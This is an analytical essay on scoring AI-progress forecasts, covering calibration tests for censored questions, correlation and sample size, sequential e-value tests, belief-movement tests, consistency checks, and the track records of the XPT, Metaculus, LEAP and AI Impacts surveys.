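A histogram of settled dates is biased because it includes only milestones that came early enough to be observed. D-calibration, a method from Haider and colleagues, includes the open questions by splitting each one across the part of its forecast that covers dates still to come.

If a forecaster gave a milestone a 75% chance of having happened by now and it hasn't, its true date must lie in the last 25% of her distribution. If she is calibrated, the date is equally likely to fall at any percentile in that range. The analyst therefore divides the question among the last three of the histogram's ten bars, adding 0.2 to the 70–80% bar, since only half of that range remains, and 0.4 to each of the final two. After doing this for every open question, the analyst uses a chi-squared test to check whether the ten bars are about equal.

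The method is circular because it assumes calibration to place the open questions and then tests for calibration. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with many very early dropouts will look calibrated whatever the model predicts. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism in *Countdown Regression* for datasets where most cases are censored.

Distant AI forecasts are an extreme case because almost all the questions are still open. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent milestones a 1% chance of happening in the first year, and five happen. A simple check at the one-year mark catches the error, since five or more would happen only 0.3% of the time if her forecasts were right. D-calibration misses it because it spreads the 95 open questions almost evenly across the histogram. The first bar reaches 13.6 and the other nine are at 9.6 each, which gives a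 p-value above 0.99.

Haider and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Three of the five models that made individual predictions failed the test on 1,105 patients with glioma, 44% of whom were censored. All five passed on 1,095 patients with breast cancer, 86% of whom were censored. The diseases differ in other ways, but it would be unwise to conclude that the models predicted better for breast cancer.

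Avati and colleagues propose a score for such data, based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is in effect a Brier score taken at every possible date and added up. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date z, and y is the date when it happens, the score is

∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. For an event that hasn't happened yet, their version, Survival-CRPS, adds up F(z)² only as far as the present. This penalises probability placed on dates that have already passed and ignores the future.

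The score, although described as proper, isn't proper when forecasters know the scoring date in advance. Suppose a forecaster spreads a milestone's probability evenly over 16 years and will be scored after four. If the milestone happens within those four years, her score includes a penalty for all the probability she gave to later dates. If it doesn't, her forecast for later dates isn't scored. She can reduce the penalty by keeping her honest forecast for the first four years and moving the remaining 75% to just after year four. This lowers her expected score from 0.98 to 0.42 (lower is better), although she doesn't believe the milestone will happen then. The problem disappears if the scorer counts only the first four years for every milestone, whether or not it has happened.

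### How many questions are enough

All of these methods need outcomes, and there are few for AI milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events whose true frequency is 50%, which is a large error. An analyst needs about 44 independent questions, all forecast at 70%, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true frequency is 60%, the analyst needs about 170.

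AI questions are rarely independent, because a faster general pace of progress makes many milestones happen early together. If n outcomes all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as slightly less than two.

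With a correlation of even 0.02 between questions, it takes about 360 to match 44 independent ones. At 0.1, no number is enough, because even an unlimited number of questions would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. The 100 milestones in the first example would then count as about nine, raising the standard error of the 25% result from 4 percentage points to 14. Finding that 25 of the 100 had happened would be compatible with a true chance of 10% or 45%.

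It is better to collect a few questions from each of many separate areas than many questions from one. If 112 questions fall into 28 unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 45 independent questions. But it is hard to think of 28 areas of AI progress that don't depend on the same chips, companies and training methods.

### Checking a record as it grows

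People who follow AI forecasts check the record every few months rather than waiting until 44 questions have settled, and some will announce that a platform is miscalibrated when the results look bad enough. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because its 5% false-alarm rate holds only for one look at a sample size chosen in advance. Each additional look raises the probability of a false alarm.

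Arnold and colleagues solve this problem with e-values, which are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's odds, reinvesting everything each time. Suppose the forecaster says 50% and the gambler thinks 70%. Each yes multiplies the gambler's money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each no multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If 50% is right, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

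The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. An analyst can therefore check the total after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20. Nine yeses in a row would be enough to reach $20. If the true frequency of yeses is 70%, reaching it typically takes about 36 questions.

When forecasts are full distributions, the gambler bets that the values from the probability integral transform are unevenly spread. Arnold and colleagues fit a curve to the values seen so far and use it to bet on the next one. This can detect errors that a final histogram misses. If a weather forecaster's predictions were too warm for the first half of a year and too cold for the second, the year's histogram could look flat, but the gambler would have won a lot of money by June. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic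 inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the method to detect when inflation forecasts start to go wrong.

AI forecasts are less suited to this betting test. Arnold and colleagues' implementation uses the first ten outcomes only to get started, so they cannot count against the forecaster. Long horizons add to the problem, because someone who issues an eight-year forecast every January makes seven more before the first one settles. To deal with this, the analyst can divide the forecasts into eight series, so that within each series one forecast settles before the next is made. The gambler bets on each series separately, and the analyst averages the winnings.

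The target must also rise if the analyst wants to be able to stop at any time. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), it becomes e·log(k)/α for forecasts k periods ahead, where e is 2.718 and α is the false-alarm rate. For eight annual periods and a 5% rate, the target is $113 instead of $20. Each series receives one new outcome every eight years, so the test is unlikely to reach this target within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

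### When a median date drifts later

The median forecast for AGI can move from 2035 one year to 2036 the next without the forecasters changing their minds. This matters because, with so few outcomes, people may judge forecasters by how their predictions change, and such a shift can look as though the forecasters keep being wrong and pushing the date back.

Suppose someone thinks a milestone has an 8.3% chance of happening in any year, given that it hasn't happened before. She then gives it a 50% chance of happening within eight years. If a year passes without it, she still thinks it has an 8.3% chance each year, so her median is still eight years away and the median date has moved one year later.

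How far the median should move depends on the shape of the forecast:

| Yearly chance, if it hasn't happened yet | Median at the start | Median after one uneventful year | Chance of "by year 8" after that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (date spread evenly over 16 years) | Year 8 | Year 8.5 | 46.7% |
| Constant at 8.3% | Year 8 | Year 9 | 45.5% |
| Falling (chance of no event by year t is 8/(8 + t)) | Year 8 | Year 10 | 43.8% |

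The last row could describe someone who suspects that the problem is either easy or very hard. Every year without success makes "very hard" more likely, so she reasonably moves her median later by two years at a time. The frequent revisions of Metaculus's AGI medians therefore don't prove error by themselves. A median can also be right to stay put or move earlier during an uneventful year, but this usually requires a sharply rising yearly chance of success or some good news.

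The probability that the milestone happens by year 8 is better to track, because it should not drift in a predictable direction. In the constant case, it falls from 50% to 45.5% after a year without the milestone. But there was also an 8.3% chance that the milestone would happen that year, raising the probability to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 50%.

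This holds only if the analyst includes the milestones that happened. Among milestones still open, probabilities for a fixed date will normally fall each year, even if every forecaster is perfectly rational. AGI is a single milestone that is still open, so a slow decline in the chance of "AGI by 2030" would be very weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts.

### Movement and uncertainty

Because a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next revision, the amount she should change her mind overall is also limited. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that doesn't require the outcome. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability, so uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational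 forecaster, movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a bet that two coin tosses will both be heads. The initial chance is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

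Suppose the price in a market on an AI milestone goes from 40% to 60%, 45%, 65% and then 50%. The movement is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.125. Uncertainty rises from 0.24 to 0.25, so the reduction is −0.01. Traders have made large revisions without becoming more certain overall.

One such path proves little, since rational traders sometimes receive contradictory news. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a question that starts at 50%, total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance if the updating is rational. It would take 52 swings of 20 points each to exceed that level. In practice, the test combines many questions and checks whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero.

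If the probability changes from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). A rational forecaster's π′ equals π on average, so this difference averages zero. The test can detect overreaction to news, which tends to move probabilities back towards 50% and makes the average positive, and underreaction, which tends to move them further from 50% and makes it negative.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than it should have been, and people who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess by itself, because someone who believed 50% would have to give answers scattered over a range nearly 50 points wide. On Betfair's large sports markets, movement and uncertainty reduction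 were about equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

That noise would be a serious problem in a thinly traded AI market. Suppose the price bounces randomly around traders' real belief with a standard deviation of two points. Each reading adds 0.0008 to the measured movement, so a year of daily readings adds 0.29, which is more than the uncertainty of a question at 50%. Monthly readings add only 0.01 over the year, so they are probably a better choice.

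Open questions about distant milestones cause the opposite problem. A probability that falls from 50% to 10% in small steps shows a large reduction in uncertainty but very little movement. Because the sample leaves out milestones that happened suddenly, a naive test would wrongly indicate that the forecaster underreacts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only if total movement is at least 3. With monthly changes of five percentage points, this would take 1,200 changes, or 100 questions followed for a year.

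An analyst also cannot apply the test to a series of predicted dates without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was about each one. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values, however volatile, could be very likely under some set of rational beliefs. An expected date that jumps from 2060 to 2040 is suspicious if the forecaster had been sure of the date to within five years, but unremarkable if her range ran from 2030 to 2150. A forecaster who updates rationally using a completely wrong model of AI progress will also pass the test easily.

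### Nested questions

Comparing forecasts made on the same day can reveal some errors. The probability of AGI by 2030 cannot exceed the probability of AGI by 2035, because AGI that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. Similarly, if a milestone requires one system to pass several tests, the probability that it passes all of them cannot exceed the probability that it passes the hardest one.

If a forecaster gives 30% to "by 2030" and 20% to "by 2035", at least one answer must be wrong by five percentage points or more. The forecasts can be improved without waiting until 2035, because changing both to 25% gives a lower combined Brier score whether the milestone happens before 2030, between 2030 and 2035, or not by 2035. Pooled forecasts can give the later date a lower probability even when no individual does, because different people may have answered the two questions.

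Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested language models in this way. They asked for forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-4's forecasts badly violated the required order on 16% of the questions, and the older GPT-3.5's did on 42%. Both models are now long out of date, so the rates matter less than the method, which found clear mistakes in forecasts running to 2040 without needing to know any outcomes.

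*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* sets out a longer list of rules. One is that the probabilities of two events must sum to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do. A forecaster who gives 50% to each of two milestones and 20% to both happening must therefore give 80% to at least one happening.

Forecasts that break a rule of probability must contain an error, but following the rule is little evidence that they are accurate. Giving AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 2% by 2040 and 3% by 2050 is coherent, and so is giving it 97%, 98% and 99%. A forecaster can also improve on one rule without improving on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious conflicts between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But serious violations of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to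 that of B given A, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

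## Scored tournaments and panels on AI progress

A few sets of AI forecasts now have enough known outcomes to score. The most closely studied set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accuracy and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

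The institute's accounts differ on how many participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. The earlier account gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a September post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later count is probably right, because the institute published it in the same month as its accuracy scores. None of the results below depends on which count is right.

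### The XPT's four AI surprises

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI outcomes that surprised both groups:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
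| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so a forecaster gives almost no probability to any exact one. The "9.3%" is therefore most naturally read as the probability that superforecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a best score of 70 or higher, and the best score turns out to be 70, her probability for that outcome counts as 10%.

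One low number is weak evidence of miscalibration, but a calibrated forecaster's numbers should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were far below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was lower than the experts'.

The four outcomes probably overstate how wrong the AI forecasts were overall. The 38 resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, and a summary of surprises leaves out questions that resolved as expected.

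The olympiad outcome also depended on who marked the answers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous site that checks public predictions about AI. Google DeepMind said that the olympiad's coordinators had graded and certified its answers. OpenAI claimed the same score that week, but it had recruited former medallists to mark its answers. If OpenAI's result had been the only one, the resolver would have had to trust graders chosen by the company.

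### Why the two groups tied overall

Although the experts did better on these four outcomes, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The institute measures accuracy in standard deviations so that it can combine questions about dollars, tonnes and test scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

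The tie is partly due to climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

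The experts in each field therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Either group might have come out ahead with a different mix of AI and climate questions, so the overall tie is of very little use to a government deciding which group to consult on AI.

The way Brier scores treat unlikely events also helps cautious forecasters. On the olympiad question, treated as a yes-or-no question about 2025, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% has 0.84. If the two forecasters who gave those probabilities also gave them to other events that didn't happen, the more cautious one would score about 0.007 better each time, so she would need 17 or 18 such events to make up for the olympiad. The XPT had many questions about unlikely events that did not happen.

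Those questions also explain why individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to unlikely events and partly to quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the benchmarks in the table, so its success over the whole set is no reason to use it for AI.

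Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would lift an average participant to around the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person but not those that most people share, and nearly everyone in the XPT seems to have underestimated progress on the benchmarks.

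### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use the short-run scores to decide whose views on long-run risk to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Scores from 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in the scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.14.

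Another problem is that the questions covered more than AI. Someone who expected fast AI progress gained on the benchmarks, but might have lost on hydrogen or carbon capture if she was optimistic about technology in general. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be a more relevant test of views on AI risk, but it would rest on even fewer outcomes. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views from the rest.

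### The Metaculus tournament

The Metaculus AI tournament, partly discussed under date forecasts, had more resolved AI questions than the XPT but covered an earlier period. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019 and offered prizes. Prieto scored the crowd's pooled forecast as it stood when each question closed.

The crowd underestimated benchmarks and overestimated computing power and publications. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant (p-values below 0.01).

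So the Metaculus crowd was not simply pessimistic about AI. But Prieto doubts that all the other categories measure AI progress. One set of questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Most of these machines run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones contain no GPUs, the chips developers usually use to train AI models. The number of papers published in six months can depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research.

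On Metaculus's log score, where a flat curve gets zero, the crowd's AI forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all resolved numerical questions on the site was 2.17. This gap is unreliable evidence that the AI forecasts were worse, because almost any sensible forecast will beat a flat curve by a lot if the question allows a much wider range of answers than anyone considers plausible. AI questions may have had narrower ranges or may have been harder.

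An earlier Metaculus series on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, had better scores. Its forecasters, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. Their forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. On 23 yes-or-no questions, they may have been slightly underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. There were too few questions to tell whether the forecasters were better or the questions were easier.

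Prieto did not find that forecasts made further in advance were less accurate, but his data don't rule out a large effect. The 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.002 for each unit of time. He doesn't give the unit, but with 69 scattered scores it is almost certainly a day. Over a year, the interval therefore includes a change of about 0.7 in either direction, as large as the crowd's average score. The comparison also covers horizons of only about two years, so it can't show that a ten-year forecast is as good as a one-year forecast.

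Crowd size made no difference either. This is less surprising, because the questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, and adding people helps most when a crowd is very small.

Earlier analyses of Metaculus reached different conclusions. One from July 2021 looked at 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus later scored all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that the forecasts were significantly better than chance, though worse than the site's average.

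The 2021 result is compatible with Prieto's, because it covered different questions and most of the recent surprises in language models came later. But it shows why it is risky to assume that a bias measured in one period will have the same direction in the next. Someone who corrected for that bias in 2021 by expecting slower progress would have made the benchmark forecasts worse.

### Steinhardt's contests

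Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran an early contest on AI benchmarks in mid-2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), he asked professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that the XPT used a year later. Progress was much faster than they expected. Steinhardt held another contest in 2022 for results in 2023, and the forecasters underestimated progress again.

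Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, who used his knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* says instead that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts are compatible if the paper is describing the first contest, before the researchers improved. Either way, the groups' ranking was not stable, so the contests do not prove that experts always predict AI better.

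The contests are still useful because the same forecasters could learn from a large miss and try again. The researchers seem to have learned more from the miss than the superforecasters did, possibly because superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where events often follow base rates and dramatic change is rare. Expecting little change also suited much of the XPT, where the no-change rule did well, but it works badly for a benchmark whose best score can double in a year.

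### LEAP's early results

AI systems have already overtaken some of the newer forecasts from the institute's monthly LEAP surveys. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

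However, the benchmark had only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment on the institute's article, so GPT-5.2's score meant five correct answers. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than their combined total.

Luck could explain part of a result like this. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the "best score" is the highest from many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely. However, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight of 15, which a model with a 14% success rate would achieve less than once in 2,000 attempts. If Todd's figure is right, the panel clearly underestimated progress on this benchmark.

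Benjamin Todd is a LEAP panelist who compared his own forecasts, and some of the panel's, with results up to October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in showing that progress has been fast. His article is still the most recent check of LEAP's forecasts against results:

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd |
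| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

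FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Results have already reached or passed every forecast in the table except Todd's 6 hours for METR's time horizon, but the timing of the comparison favours that outcome. Only the forecast about work tasks had reached its deadline when Todd wrote. As with date questions, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, because the best score on a benchmark can't go down, but it can prove too high only when the year is over.

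Todd's own record was less one-sided. Two of his five forecasts were much too low. The other three fell within the ranges he had given, although some of those questions were still open. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

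Some LEAP questions will need more judgement. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but nobody can fairly score those forecasts until the solution is formally validated, which Todd notes could take several years.

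### AI systems against superforecasters

LEAP has also asked when AI will become better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis suggesting that AI systems had already matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

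AI systems may match superforecasters without beating them, so the question could stay open for a while. Good Judgment also disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the problem it describes is real.

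The seasonal Metaculus Cup that finished in September 2026 avoids the problem, because people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This doesn't settle the LEAP question, which is about a particular group of superforecasters on a particular test. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes from both results that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. If that is right, the superforecasters' median of 2028 was probably too late, and the other two groups' medians were later still.

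### One miss or a lasting bias

These results could mean that forecasters have a lasting tendency to underestimate AI, or that they made one wrong assumption about language models that affected dozens of questions. A lasting bias would be a reason to expect faster progress than forecasters do today, while a single shared error would be a reason to widen the ranges in their current forecasts in both directions.

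How surprising the XPT results are depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, only about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time. If they were really one outcome measured four times, averages that low would occur 9.7% and 24.6% of the time. The superforecasters' result would then be only moderately surprising, and the experts' result hardly surprising at all.

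The same problem affects comparisons between the groups. Experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives the experts a 65-to-1 advantage if the four outcomes are independent, but the advantage is about 3 to 1 if they count as one outcome. The correct figure is between these, since four questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones.

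There is good reason to think the correlation was high. All four outcomes depended on language models getting better quickly, and the participants expected the money and ideas behind that improvement to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their expectations with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
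|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Combined growth over three years | 2 to 5 times | 3 to 8 times | 10 to 600 times |

The last row multiplies the other two over three years and leaves out improvements in chips. Someone who expects fivefold growth will forecast much lower scores on MATH, MMLU and every similar test than someone who expects fiftyfold growth. A single belief about spending could therefore produce four low forecasts. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, but they fit the later progress much better.

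Todd gives a similar explanation for his own misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low.

The main argument for a lasting bias is that forecasters repeated the same kind of mistake after seeing it. They underestimated progress on benchmarks in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025, when the earlier misses were well known. If the cause had been a single wrong assumption about language models, ChatGPT should have corrected it. Another plausible reason for the mistake to recur is that benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this. People who extend the early part of the curve in a straight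 line will repeat the mistake on each new benchmark.

But three years of forecasts provide only about three independent tests. If each year's forecasts were equally likely to prove too low or too high, all three would prove too low one time in eight. The Metaculus tournament adds little independent evidence, because its benchmark questions cover much of the same period.

Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much progress. In a 2025 survey, they predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, would rise from 72% to around 90%. It reached only about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some of the forecasters had reasoned that scores climb quickly in the steep part of the S-curve, a lesson Todd had missed, and this led them to overestimate the score.

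Only one of the five public predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 came true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But Todd also finds that AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

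Forecasters without a background in AI, including superforecasters, have repeatedly underestimated how well language models would do on hard benchmarks, but the evidence fits a bias limited to some kinds of questions better than a general one. It would be reasonable to raise their forecasts for similar new benchmarks somewhat, though three partly independent tests are too few to establish by how much. The same correction would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse, and there is no evidence yet that it would improve forecasts of economic effects or AGI dates.

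Forecasts made in 2026 will be a better test, because the forecasters knew about both the earlier misses and the faster trend. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate once he took both into account at the end of 2025. If LEAP's 2026 forecasts are too high about as often as too low, the earlier errors probably came from a few shared surprises. The comparison should include every question that has reached its deadline, not only those on which AI systems have already beaten the forecast.

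## Surveys of AI researchers

Few AI researchers have entered scored tournaments, but thousands have answered surveys. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. Newspapers mostly quote the date for human-level AI, which nobody can fully score yet. But the surveys also cover dozens of narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and some of the 2016 answers are now old enough to check.

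### How the answers become a date

Respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. AI Impacts randomly assigns them to one of two question formats. Half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that each respondent in the 2023 survey answered questions about four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 forecasts.

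Each forecast consists of only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each forecast. Gamma distributions are lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. They then average the curves. For example, the pooled chance that a task is feasible by 2040 is the mean of the individual curves' chances for 2040. The headline date is the year in which the pooled chance reaches 50%.

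A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that some of the worst fits matched two points but missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that matched every point barely changed the pooled result.

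Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave to machines being able to do every occupation by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a pooled figure near 50% matches hardly any respondent's view.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Levermore graded all 32 narrow milestones from the first survey. He used only the fixed-probability answers, because the earliest year in the fixed-year questions was still more than three years away. Nobody can observe directly whether a laboratory could have done something within a year, so he counted a milestone as feasible 5.5 years after the survey if somebody had publicly achieved it by the time he was writing, a year later.

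He judged that 10 milestones had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. To score them, he rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and raised the few below 10% to 10%. His table of verdicts gives these results:

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Judged to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

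These results are too few to establish calibration. The seven milestones given a 50% chance included sorting long lists, which AI systems had achieved, and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had not. Three successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 82%. The only milestone given a 90% chance was winning at poker. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true half the time would still have an even chance of being right on a single question.

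Six of the 24 milestones at 10% happened, but this is weak evidence that respondents expected too little progress, because their answers imply a higher average chance by 5.5 years. For example, they gave translation between languages a 10% chance within three years and 50% within seven, and a straight line between those answers gives about 35% at 5.5 years. Doing this for the whole group gives an average of 17%, or about four expected successes. The difference between four and six is well within the range of luck.

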